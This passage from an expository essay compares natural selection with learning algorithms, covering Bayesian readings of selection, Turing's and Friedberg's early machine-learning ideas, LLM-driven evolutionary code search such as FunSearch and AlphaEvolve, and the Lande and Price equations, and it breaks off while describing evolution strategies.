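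He doesn't ask whether real mutation rates match the rate at which environments change, and the inference is good only if they do. The typical mutation rate of one in a million per gene copy would suit a world in which the best variant of a gene changes about once in a million generations. Many environments change much faster, for example between wet and dry years.

A population can grow much less when its mutation rate doesn't match the rate at which the environment changes. Suppose the environment switches every 1,000 generations between favouring A by 10% and favouring B by 10%, in a population large enough for drift not to matter. With a mutation rate of one in a million in each direction, the newly favoured type starts out so rare that it needs about 113 generations to reach half the population. With a rate of one in a thousand, which matches the environment, it needs about 41. The higher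 rate also produces more copies of the wrong type, but the faster recovery far outweighs this, and over each 1,000 generations the population grows about 370 times as much as it would at the lower rate.

A real organism can't easily get that advantage, because much the same machinery copies all its genes. At one mutation per thousand gene copies, a bacterium with 4,000 genes would pass on about four mutations to each descendant. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* gives a typical *E. coli* rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for the entire genome. Koskela and colleagues prove that, when mutation is fast enough, the family trees of a population under selection look like those of a population without selection. They call fast mutation a very strong assumption in biology, where mutation is typically slow.

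The types that mutations produce fit Bayes' rule no better than the mutation rate does. Many mutations break an enzyme. In the hidden Markov reading, such a mutation corresponds to a chance that the environment will change to favor the broken enzyme, and for most enzymes that never happens. The mathematics of the match is correct, but it fits a population best when there are a few working types and the environment changes which one it favors about as often as they mutate into one another.

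Filter designers also have to deal with wrong assumptions about change. Pathiraja and Wacker analyse a simple filter whose model of the world contains an unknown bias, and let the "fitness" of each candidate depend partly on the population average. Exactly one setting both minimises the long-run error and makes the filter's stated uncertainty equal its real error. In most cases, that setting requires fitness to depend on the population. This dependence breaks the match with Bayes' rule when the model is right, but here it compensates for the model's bias.

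### A population against a Bayesian

In *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated population and a Bayesian algorithm the same task of finding out which of two possible fitness landscapes was the real one. In one landscape, type A is r times as fit as type B, and in the other, B is r times as fit as A. The real landscape was the one that favours A in every run.

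The population follows the Moran model, with one birth and one replacement at a time, as in the earlier example with five individuals. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, but fitness has no effect on who gets replaced. There is no mutation. The researchers treat A's share of the population as the population's confidence that A is fitter, and a share above 50% as the answer that A is fitter. In their main example, the population has 1,000 members, split evenly between the two types at the start, and r is 2. They also tried r = 1.2.

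The Bayesian algorithm starts with a probability of 50% for each landscape. At each step it calculates which mix of A and B would make the next birth and death most informative, and sets the population to that mix. It then runs one Moran step and updates its probability according to whether the number of As rose, fell or stayed the same. For r = 2, the chosen mix settles at 734 As out of 1,000.

The researchers ran each method 12,000 times for 150 steps, and the Bayesian algorithm's error rate fell fastest. Its average confidence levelled off after about a hundred steps, while A's share of the population took about ten thousand. The algorithm's confidence also varied much more from run to run.

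The hundredfold gap is less impressive than it sounds, because in a population of 1,000, A's share can't change by more than a thousandth per step. It would take 490 steps to go from 50% to 99% even if every step raised it. At the start, a rise in the number of As is twice as probable if A is the fitter type, so a single rise takes a Bayesian's confidence that A is fitter from 50% to 67%, while A's share goes from 50% to 50.1%. The Bayesian's confidence also fluctuates more for the same reason, since an unlucky step halves the Bayesian's odds but hardly changes the population.

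It is fairer to compare how often each gives the wrong answer, and that result depends on how the mix is set. Miller-Dickson and colleagues also tested a Bayesian that had to use the population's own mix at each step, and it did about as well as naming the majority type. Near an even mix, each rise in A's share doubles the odds in favour of A and each fall halves them, so the Bayesian favours A almost exactly when A is in the majority. A Bayesian that chose its mixes at random did worse than the population. The advantage therefore came from choosing informative experiments, which a population can't do. Its mix at each step is whatever the last step left, and selection moves it steadily away from the most informative mixes.

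The comparison leaves out a drawback of those experiments. A population held at 734 As keeps more than a quarter of its members in the inferior type, even after the algorithm has identified that type with near certainty. The Bayesian also starts with information that no population has, including the exact value of r and the probability of each birth and death in either landscape.

Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that slow and steady change protects a population from committing too early to a mistake. Their simulations don't test this, because the environment never changes and both types start common. A single mutant is much more likely to die out. In the Moran model, one twice as fit as the rest of the population still dies out half the time.

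### Each mutant as an experiment

Jacopo Iacovacci thinks that the Bayesian reading can't accommodate mutation properly, and in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* he proposes a causal one instead. In a clinical trial, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Researchers get round this by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Iacovacci points out that a mutant bacterium's parent is a good comparison, because it has the same genes apart from the mutation and lives in the same place. The mutation is the treatment, the parent is the control, and the difference in fitness between mutant and parent is the effect. In his account, selection keeps the mutations that do no harm.

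His argument assumes asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, in an environment that doesn't change. Mutations must occur independently of whether they would help, which is roughly true of changes to single letters of DNA. One individual's mutation must also not affect the fitness of others. This rules out cases like the moths whose fitness depends on how common their colour is, although he shows that the results hold approximately when such dependence is weak and mutations are rare.

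Let τⱼ be the average change in fitness that mutation causes among the offspring of type j, counting unmutated offspring as zero. The expected fitness of an offspring of type j is then wⱼ + τⱼ. Type j makes up a fraction xⱼwⱼ/w̄ of all parents, weighted by number of offspring, so the mean fitness of the next generation is the sum of xⱼwⱼ(wⱼ + τⱼ)/w̄. Subtracting the present mean w̄ gives

change in mean fitness = Var(w)/w̄ + E[wτ]/w̄

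Var(w) is the variance of fitness in the population, and E[wτ] is the population average of w × τ. The variance term is selection's contribution and can't be negative. The other term is mutation's contribution, and it is usually negative because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

In the flask where 90% of the cells have a fitness of 2 and 10% have a fitness of 3, the mean is 2.1 and the variance is 0.09, so selection adds 0.09 ÷ 2.1, or 0.043, to mean fitness. If one in a hundred offspring of either strain is a damaged mutant with a fitness of 1, τ is −0.01 for the slow strain and −0.02 for the fast one. E[wτ] is then −0.024, so mutation subtracts 0.024 ÷ 2.1, or 0.011, and mean fitness rises from 2.1 to 2.131. If the damaged cells produce only damaged offspring, the flask eventually holds 98.5% fast cells and 1.5% damaged ones. The effects of selection and mutation then cancel,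 and mean fitness stays at 2.97.

The formula is a case of the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of any trait changes. Iacovacci acknowledges that the identity holds without any assumptions about causes, but he adds that, under his conditions, the mutation term measures the causal effect of mutations on fitness. That seems right, and useful to a biologist who wants to estimate such effects from pairs of parents and offspring.

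He also argues that his account can explain the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest type, and that the Bayesian account can't. In the flask, a fast cell leaves three descendants. If mutation damaged more than two-thirds of them, each fast cell would leave fewer than one faithful copy on average, and the damaged cells would outgrow the fast ones. Plain Bayes' rule has no counterpart to this, but the hidden Markov model does. The engineer might be monitoring a fault that never returns once it clears. Each day she gets a reading that favours the fault by three to one, but she believes the fault has more than a two-thirds chance of clearing each night. Her confidence that it is still there will fall towards zero, even though every reading favours it.

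The claim that evolution itself infers the effects is harder to accept. In a trial, somebody estimates the effect by subtracting the control group's result from the treated group's. In the flask, mutants and parents divide at their own rates and nothing calculates a difference. Selection doesn't respond to the difference between a mutant and its parent either, because whether a type spreads depends on how its fitness compares with the population mean. A slow cell might produce a mutant with a fitness of 2.5, a clear improvement on its parent, but the fast strain would still drive it out. A fast cell's mutant with a fitness of 2.9 is worse than its parent, but it spreads as long as the mean stays below 2.9. Comparing a mutant with its parent gives the same answer as comparing it with the mean only while the rest of the population is of the parent's type.

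Chance further weakens the match with Bayes' rule. Iacovacci's theorem assumes an infinite population, and he leaves drift to future work. In a finite population, a mutation that arises once and improves fitness by 1% is lost by chance 98 times out of a hundred, so a single trial is too small a sample to judge the mutation reliably. Biologists can average the results of many such trials, but they are then making the inference themselves.

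## Where new candidates come from

Selection can't bring back a mutation that has died out, and in general reweighting can't add new candidates. If a leaking seal is causing the engineer's pump to fail but isn't one of her three explanations, more gauge readings will only make her confident in whichever of the three fits least badly.

The pump with twenty yes-or-no design choices shows how much the source of candidates matters. Suppose each correct choice increases the flow a little and the first design has ten choices right. Each search below builds one design per trial and keeps whichever design has pumped the most water so far.

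| How the search makes its next design | Average number of trials to get all twenty right |
| --- | --- |
| A fresh design at random | about 1,050,000 |
| The best design so far, with one choice flipped at random | about 59 |
| The best design so far, with a known mistake corrected | 10 |

Selection works the same way in every row. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that picking the better of two attempts, however shrewdly, does not by itself improve on exhaustive search. The search also needs some way to choose new attempts that resemble the best old ones. Natural selection gets this from inheritance, because a mutant is nearly identical to its parent. A designer can also choose which change to make.

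### Turing's child machine

According to *Digital Genesis* (2015), a history of evolution on computers, the idea of running an evolutionary process on a machine seems to have arisen independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. Alan Turing raised it in a 1948 research report and developed it two years later. He wanted a program that could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

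In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed a shortcut of writing a simpler program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Since nobody could expect to get the child machine right the first time, the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learnt, and then try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

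Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution, partly because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages" and an intelligent observer can judge sooner. He thought it equally important that the experimenter isn't limited to random mutations. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. In the pump example, this reduces the number of trials from 59 to ten.

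The argument depends on the experimenter being able to trace the cause. Later in the same paper, Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. Such an experimenter can still judge which machine is better, but he loses much of his advantage in choosing what to change.

Turing also wanted a learning machine to include some randomness. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average, since some guesses are repeats. But counting in order can run into a long stretch without solutions. Turing thought that a very large number of behaviours would satisfy a teacher, and that random search would then work better. He also argued that evolution cannot search systematically,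 because nothing could keep track of which combinations of genes had already been tried.

Turing built one child machine that learnt from rewards and punishments. He taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that if a pupil receives only rewards and punishments, the information that reaches it can't exceed their number. He compared this to making a child discover the text of a poem by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine instructions in a language as well.

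### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student at Harvard, tested a much blinder search in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* describes how he used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The learner filled the 64 instruction positions in a program, Herman ran the program, and the teacher reported whether it had succeeded. One task was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise) and put the result in a particular place.

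The learner scored instructions individually. Friedberg explained in 1958 that, for each position in the program, it favoured the instruction that had appeared there most often in successful programs. It therefore combined random variation with a kind of selection. It received one bit of information per trial.

Friedberg's machine did solve some very simple problems, but extremely slowly. *Some experiments in machine learning*, a 1959 conference paper, reports that the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. The paper estimates that a task combining two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing.

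The estimate assumes that the machine gets no credit until both halves work at once. If each half works one time in 300,000, both will work together one time in 90 billion. If the machine could learn the first half and keep it while learning the second, learning both would take only twice as long as learning one.

Minsky judged the machine more harshly, estimating that it took about a thousand times as long to learn as pure chance would. If his figure and the several hundred thousand errors refer to the same task, writing fresh random programs would have produced a success within several hundred tries. The errors would then reflect how badly the learner searched, and the estimate of a million hours would be little evidence of how rare working programs are.

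A machine that learns from its successes can do worse than one that learns nothing. Friedberg and two colleagues attributed part of this problem to what Minsky calls the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills. In many difficult problems, a small change to a candidate makes either no difference or a large one. The search landscape is therefore mostly flat with sudden steps, and a search that makes only small changes can wander across the flat areas without learning anything. A program that differs from a failed one by a single instruction usually fails too, so a new random program, which is independent of the earlier failure, can be a better next attempt.

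The same thing would happen to the pump if no water came out until all twenty choices were right. Flipping one choice at a time would then take more than a million trials, which is no better than picking a new design at random each time.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the method in *A Learning Machine*. They compared it with versions that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed, because even after their changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the system was still slightly worse than chance. He argued that each change had only made the search take larger steps, which moved its behavior, and therefore its performance, closer to that of random sampling. The researchers had their clearest success when they split a problem into parts and solved them in order, without using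 any scoring.

Minsky thought the deeper fault was in credit assignment. An instruction is useful only as part of a group that does some job, so a score for each instruction in each position means very little. He doubted that any learning scheme could be generally useful unless it could build on its earlier results, starting with easy problems and combining their solutions to solve harder ones.

Friedberg was not satisfied either. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the first person who noticed that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

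Blind variation can work despite this failure, as it did in evolution. Minsky allowed for this, but he suggested that even evolution must have developed special machinery early on, such as the exchange of segments between chromosomes, to handle groups of genes that solve part of a problem. A mutation may also make a leg bone slightly longer or an enzyme slightly slower and leave a working animal, which gives selection small differences to act on. Very few changes to one of Herman's 64-instruction programs have such small effects.

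### Campbell's claim that all new knowledge starts blind

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that human thought also depends on blind variation. (He is not the Campbell who describes natural selection as Bayesian inference.) He held that every real gain in knowledge requires a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a means of keeping the ones selected. Variations are "blind" in his sense if they are no more likely to occur when they would be correct, and if a guess made after a failure doesn't correct that failure. Some variations can still be more likely than others.

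Thinkers make informed guesses. An engineer checks the inlet before the paint colour, and if a wide inlet draws in air, she tries a narrower one. Campbell regarded the knowledge behind such guesses as a shortcut that somebody originally gained through blind trials. He also thought that the shortcuts themselves include blind trials, as when a person tries out moves in imagination instead of making them.

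This answer conflates a claim about the guesses people make now with a claim about where their knowledge originally came from. The first claim is usually false. If the engineer has a 90% chance of getting each of the twenty choices right, independently of the others, she will get the whole design right 12% of the time. She therefore needs about eight attempts on average, compared with about a million for blind guessing. Even if her chance on each choice is only 60%, she needs about 27,000. Her guesses favour the correct design, so they aren't blind by Campbell's own definition.

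The historical claim is harder to test, because Campbell can treat any successful informed guess as a sign of earlier blind ones. Gradient descent is an awkward case for him because the program works out each step from the error, so the step isn't a blind trial, yet the network ends up with knowledge it didn't have at the start. He could reply that people found the method by blind variation, but that would explain only where the method came from, not how the network learnt from its data.

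Campbell's argument is stronger where existing knowledge runs out. What the engineer knows can make her search much smaller, but if it leaves four two-way choices unsettled, she still has sixteen designs to try and no reason to prefer any one of them.

### Letting a language model write the mutations

Recent systems keep the selection step of an evolutionary algorithm but change where the mutations come from. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel explain in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) that mutation in classical genetic algorithms alters symbols without regard to what they mean. In the newer systems, a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) reads an existing program, often with its score, and writes a version that might do better.

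Google DeepMind's FunSearch is the best-known early example. One of the problems it worked on, the cap set problem, uses a grid of 6,561 points, each with eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The aim is to choose as many points as possible without choosing three that form a line. One cycle of the search goes as follows.

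1. Before the search starts, a person writes a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. Only the short function that sets the priorities will evolve.
2. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of such functions, called islands. It picks an island, samples a few of its high-scoring functions and puts them in the prompt, the text that the language model receives.
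3. The language model writes a new function in the same style.
4. An evaluator runs the program with the new function. If the program crashes or takes too long, the system discards the function. Otherwise, the function's score is the number of points in the resulting set.
5. The new function joins the island. From time to time, the system clears out the islands that are doing worst and restarts them with functions from the others.

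FunSearch found a function that gives a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the best earlier set had 496. It needed many attempts to get results like this. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, cites two million programs for a single instance of a related problem, at a cost of $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs a similar cycle on whole codebases instead of a single function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. According to Smith, AlphaEvolve was tested on more than fifty mathematical problems. It matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of them, and beat it on about 20%.

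Random mutation takes almost no computing, so a classical algorithm can run millions of evaluations over a large population. Edits by a language model are far more expensive, and systems that use one at every step often keep only a few dozen or a few hundred candidates. Whether the model's edits are worth the extra money depends on how much better they are than random ones.

In a model where a candidate's quality is a single number with no upper limit, Brandenberger and colleagues show that a small difference can be enough. A fresh candidate's quality is a random draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A mutant keeps a fixed percentage of its parent's quality and gains or loses a random amount. If that random amount also has a standard deviation of 1, and the search always mutates the best candidate so far, the results after 1,000 tries are roughly these.

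| Source of candidates | Best quality after 1,000 tries |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh candidates only | 3 |
| Mutants that keep 90% of the parent's quality | 23 |
| Mutants that keep 100% | 400 |
| Mutants that keep 101% | 500,000 |

If mutants keep less than 100% of their parent's quality on average, progress eventually becomes very slow, because a better parent has more quality to lose and its mutants need more luck to beat it. At exactly 100%, quality rises in proportion to the number of tries, and above 100% it rises exponentially. Blind mutation of programs is slow because a random change to a good program nearly always damages it. A language model that understands the program may do better.

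But real problems have a best possible score, and an editor that reliably improves a poor program may be unable to improve an excellent one. The theorem explains why a slight bias towards improvement would be valuable, but it doesn't establish whether language models have one.

### Language-model mutation without selection

If language models are good editors, we might expect them to produce a greater variety of useful programs than chance does. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested the variety, but not the usefulness, by removing selection. A language model mutated a small program for steering an agent around a grid, then mutated the result, and so on for 300 steps. The researchers accepted every valid program, whatever it did. They used 50 wordings of the instruction with each of three starting programs, which gave 150 chains.

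The researchers counted the different programs and structures each chain visited. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as "turn left" in place of "turn right". In 87% of the chains, the language model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, and the median was about ten. Many of its chains ended up alternating between the same few programs. Chains of random mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a randomly generated one, visited about 143 structures each.

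The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The researchers ran 30 more chains with each of four wordings. When they asked for "exploratory modifications", the chains averaged 140 structures, about as many as random mutation produced. When they asked for a program "with a small mutation applied", the average was 1.7. The number also varied by model. In single chains, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225.

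We would expect this from an informed source of candidates. What a model has learnt about good programs makes some edits more probable than others, and if it strongly prefers certain programs, it will keep returning to them. This helps if the solution is near the kind of program the model tends to write, and hurts if it isn't. Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure what the programs could do, and a thousand random structures may all be useless, so we can't tell from their counts whether the preference helps or hurts more often. Their programs were also all in one small artificial language, and models are trained on far more code in languages like Python.

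Lack of variety can make a search much slower on some problems. Brandenberger and colleagues prove this for a puzzle in which a search must find a hidden string of bits. Each new candidate is a fact about whether a random selection of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the search can combine two facts into a third. For a string of 20 bits, a search that can hold 20 facts needs a few dozen queries, while one that can hold only ten needs about a thousand. FunSearch uses islands for a similar reason, to stop one successful family of programs from taking over everywhere.

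### Which part of the hybrids does the work

When a system like AlphaEvolve succeeds, the cause could be the language model, the inheritance of good programs or the feedback from the evaluator. It could also be the number of attempts, because a good model that makes thousands of separate attempts will sometimes produce an excellent one. To check this, researchers have to compare the full system with repeated fresh attempts on the same budget. Developers often omit this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) audited 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, and found that none had included it.

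Smith made the comparison for his own system and didn't get the result he wanted. He had built an agent that follows the scientific method: at each step it states a hypothesis, predicts a score, changes its code, runs a test and reconciles the outcome with the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent proposes a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short recurring patterns in DNA where certain proteins attach. The agent's algorithm scored 0.842 on a benchmark where STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803, and it ran eleven times faster.

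Smith then registered a plan to test ten versions of the loop, with various parts removed or changed, against repeated one-shot attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat the one-shot attempts. The loop that used the full scientific method did worse than the one-shot attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens (chunks of text). A bare loop did best, giving the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. On a separate set of data, the best program from a loop and the best one-shot program scored within 0.002 of each other.

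Smith concludes that such agents don't reason beyond what they learned in training, and that automated research consists of sampling, selection and remixing. This is a lot to conclude from one family of problems. Biologists have worked on finding DNA patterns for over thirty years, so a language model's training data will include a great deal about it. Smith's agents could also search the web, and they mostly looked up known patterns and standard algorithms. A loop can add little if training has already supplied most of what a good solution needs.

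Yang and Shi gave their systems tasks that required discovering things the model couldn't have known. In most of them, a language model had to improve a prompt or a short Python function after seeing some of the cases it got wrong. The system always kept a record of the best version. In some runs the model edited that version, and in others it went back to the original every time. The researchers allowed at most eight evaluations for prompts and twelve for code. These were the average scores over seven tasks, on cases that the search hadn't used.

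| What the model saw of its failures | Restarting from the original | Editing the best version so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first four | 0.633 | 0.946 |
| A summary of all of them, with correct answers | 0.789 | 0.928 |

The score was 0.515 with no feedback. Inheritance added an average of 0.238 across the four kinds of feedback in the original plan, more than any other change the researchers tried. On three of the tasks, they also had a larger model write the revisions, and it did no better.

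One of the tasks shows why inheritance helped so much. The system had to send customer messages to one of six queues, but the original prompt didn't contain the queues' names. Without feedback, the model never produced the right names and scored zero. When it restarted from the original prompt each time, it received the same four failures and scored 0.500. When it edited the best version instead, the names it had already added stayed in the prompt, so those cases dropped off the list of failures and new ones took their place. The score rose to 0.925.

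Inheritance served as a memory in an experiment with twelve types of banking query. Many runs lost information because the model didn't write it down. When Yang and Shi added a sentence telling it to copy any facts from the feedback into the prompt, the average score rose from 0.372 to 0.856. With the same sentence but no inheritance, the model copied four labels in every run and scored 0.317.

This is close to the language channel that Turing wanted. Unlike a bacterium, the model gets feedback that contains the right answer, not just a reward or punishment, so it can correct its mistake directly.

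Yang and Shi acknowledge that they designed many of their tasks to favour methods that accumulate rules. On two tasks that the model could already do, interpreting dates and understanding negation, inheritance made almost no difference. This fits Smith's result. Fresh attempts can keep up when the model already has the knowledge, but they fall behind when the system has to collect it from feedback over several rounds. The results also count against Smith's broader conclusion, because the model could not have learned the six queue names in training. The runs were short and mostly used small models, though, so the effect may differ in size in a search like AlphaEvolve's.

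Whether fresh attempts or evolution works better can also depend on the budget, meaning the total number of programs that a language model may write. Oved and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, fixed this budget and varied how it was split between fresh starts and later generations. Yang and Shi report that the ranking of the strategies could reverse when the budget changed. A developer who compares the two methods at a single budget may therefore pick the wrong one for a longer search.

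Friedberg's machine had none of a language model's general knowledge about programs. A language model can rewrite a whole group of instructions at once and still produce a program that runs, so it can make progress where small changes don't affect the score and Friedberg's learner wandered. It is much worse at predicting which change will solve a problem that nobody has solved. FunSearch needed about two million programs, far more than it would have needed if its model could predict what a better function looked like. Campbell was wrong to think that new guesses have to be blind, but even a well-informed proposer eventually has to try changes without being able to predict which will work. From there, the search depends on an outside test and on keeping the candidates that pass.

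## How feedback reaches the parts

An outside test scores a whole design, which may have thousands of parts. When a bacterium divides or dies, all of its 4,000 or so genes share the result. If a cell carries one mutation that raises its fitness by 3% and another that lowers it by 2%, it does about 1% better than its neighbours, so both mutations spread. The harmful mutation will become rarer only if another line of cells has the helpful one without it.

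Gradient descent gives each parameter its own correction. In a neural network, backpropagation computes these corrections by working backwards from the error. For example, a network with only two parameters might multiply its input, 2, by the first parameter, 3, to get 6, and then multiply 6 by the second parameter, 0.5, to get an output of 3. If the right answer is 4, and the error is the square of the gap, the error is 1.

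1. The error falls by 2 for each unit that the output rises, as long as the change is small.
2. The second parameter multiplies 6, so the output rises by 6 per unit of that parameter. Its slope is −2 × 6 = −12.
3. The output rises by 0.5 for each unit of the intermediate value, so the slope for that value is −2 × 0.5 = −1.
4. The first parameter multiplies the input, 2, so its slope is −1 × 2 = −2.

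With a step size of 0.01, the parameters become 3.02 and 0.62, and the error drops from 1 to 0.07. Without backpropagation, a program could find the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time and running the network again, but a network with seven billion parameters would need seven billion runs for every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly as much computation as two extra runs, however many parameters there are. This works because the program has access to every stage of the calculation and each stage changes smoothly with the parameters, but nobody can write down such a calculation for a bacterium's descendants.

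### Selection climbs only where there is variation

A population partly makes up for this with numbers. One rabbit's survival reveals little about the value of long legs, but if long-legged rabbits leave more offspring on average, the next generation will have longer legs. Biologists describe the change with the Lande equation:

change in mean traits = G × β

β is the fitness gradient. For each trait, it gives the rise in relative fitness per unit of that trait, with the other traits held fixed. G is a matrix of heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, counting only the differences that offspring inherit.

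Suppose a rabbit's relative fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra centimetre of leg and by 0.3 for each extra millimetre of fur. The heritable variance is 2 for leg length and 0.1 for fur thickness. The covariance is −0.4, because the genes that lengthen legs tend to thin the fur. In one generation, the averages change as follows:

leg length: 2 × 0.1 + (−0.4) × 0.3 = +0.08 cm

fur thickness: (−0.4) × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.01 mm

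The fur gets thinner even though thicker fur would help. The population still climbs, because the gain from longer legs (0.1 × 0.08) exceeds the loss from thinner fur (0.3 × 0.01), but it doesn't take the steepest route. If all the rabbits had inherited the same fur thickness, the fur row of G would contain only zeros and selection couldn't change the fur, however much thicker fur would help. Selection changes an average by changing the proportions of different types, which has no effect on a trait they all share. Gradient descent can adjust a parameter that has never varied, because it computes the slope directly and doesn't need variation in a population.

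### Frank's common law

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, derives this result and many learning algorithms from the Price equation, the accounting identity for changes in averages. If w is relative fitness, with an average of 1, and z is a trait, the identity is

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance is selection's contribution, and Δz is how much offspring differ from their parents. If the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait has slope β, the covariance equals β times the variance of z, which gives the Lande equation for one trait. With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix.

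Frank then writes any such change in the form

change = M × f + b + noise

The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales it in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier steps.

| Process | Metric M | Bias b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits in the population | Changes between parent and offspring |
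| Plain gradient descent | One step size for every parameter | None |
| Newton's method | Larger steps where the slope changes slowly | None |
| Adam, a common method for training neural networks | A separate step size for each parameter, set from past slopes | Momentum |

Frank calls the law a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The savings accounts that matched Bayes' rule also satisfy the Price equation, so satisfying it is no evidence that a process learns. The law is more useful for showing where processes differ. A programmer chooses or calculates M, while a population's M is whatever variation it has, which selection tends to use up. In a population, the force f is an average slope across all members, and it equals the local gradient only when they are closely bunched. Frank earlier saw little in the resemblance between Bayesian updating and selection, but he now includes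 Bayesian updating among the law's special cases.

The Lande equation can also be reached from the replicator equation. A population may have too many types to track, so a modeller may describe it with a few numbers, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve. The replicator equation would soon push the population out of that family of shapes. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, prove that natural gradient descent stays within the family and follows the replicator equation as closely as possible, measured by the squared error in each type's growth rate. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the whole distribution, instead of how much it changes the parameters. For a bell curve with a fixed spread, it moves the mean by the covariance matrix times the gradient of mean fitness, which is the Lande equation. The theorem is about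 parameters that describe a population, so it doesn't show that selection is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the weights of one network.

### Following the gradient on average

A search can follow the slope of the error without calculating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a single network that mutates repeatedly. Each mutation changes every parameter by its own random number, drawn from a bell curve. In one version, the program keeps a mutation if the error doesn't rise and otherwise undoes it. The random numbers are as likely to raise a parameter as to lower it, but the program rejects more of the changes in the harmful direction, so on average the parameters move down the slope.

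Whitelam and colleagues prove that, as the mutations become very small, this process becomes gradient descent plus random noise. The average step has length σ ÷ √(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. In a second version, the program sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, and the average step is proportional to the slope, as in ordinary gradient descent. They find a similar correspondence in simulations with mutations of finite size.

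Steps that follow the gradient on average can still be mostly noise. With a million parameters, the noise in a typical step of the first version is about 700σ long, nearly 1,800 times the useful movement. The useful movements all point the same way, so they add up faster than the noise does, but on a constant slope they need about three million steps to catch up. Two searches can therefore follow the same gradient on average but progress at very different rates.

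Natural populations also depart from the conditions under which such proofs hold.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
| --- | --- |
| Each genotype's fitness stays fixed | The slope changes as the population moves. It may even lead downhill overall, as when cheats replace cooperators. |
| Mutations are very small | Selection responds to fitness some distance away, so a lineage can jump a narrow dip or miss a narrow peak. |
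| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The population drifts towards whatever mutation produces most often. |
| Genotypes vary continuously | DNA changes letter by letter, so there are differences between neighbours but no true slope. |
| Mutants arise one at a time, or genes mix freely | Good mutations in separate asexual lines compete with each other, and the population can split. |

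A population can split at a saddle point, where fitness rises in some directions and falls in others. Suppose a bird species has medium beaks, and smaller or larger beaks would be better, but any change in wing length would be worse. Gradient descent follows one path from such a point, but a population has members on both sides of it. If the two sides don't interbreed, one may evolve small beaks while the other evolves large ones. The average beak size could stay the same even after no bird has a medium beak. If the birds mate freely, recombination keeps producing medium beaks and tends to hold the population together.

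### Estimating a gradient from scores

Evolution strategies use a population of networks to estimate the slope for one parent network. The modern version works as follows.

1. Make N copies of the parent and add a random perturbation σεᵢ to each one, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter.
2. Run each copy and record its score Rᵢ.
3. Subtract the average score from each Rᵢ and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result Zᵢ.
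4. Multiply each εᵢ by its Zᵢ, average the products, and move the parent by α times that average.

The estimate of the gradient behind this procedure is

estimated gradient = (1 ÷ Nσ) × the sum of Rᵢεᵢ over all N copies

and the update is

new parameters = old parameters + (α ÷ N) × the sum of Zᵢεᵢ

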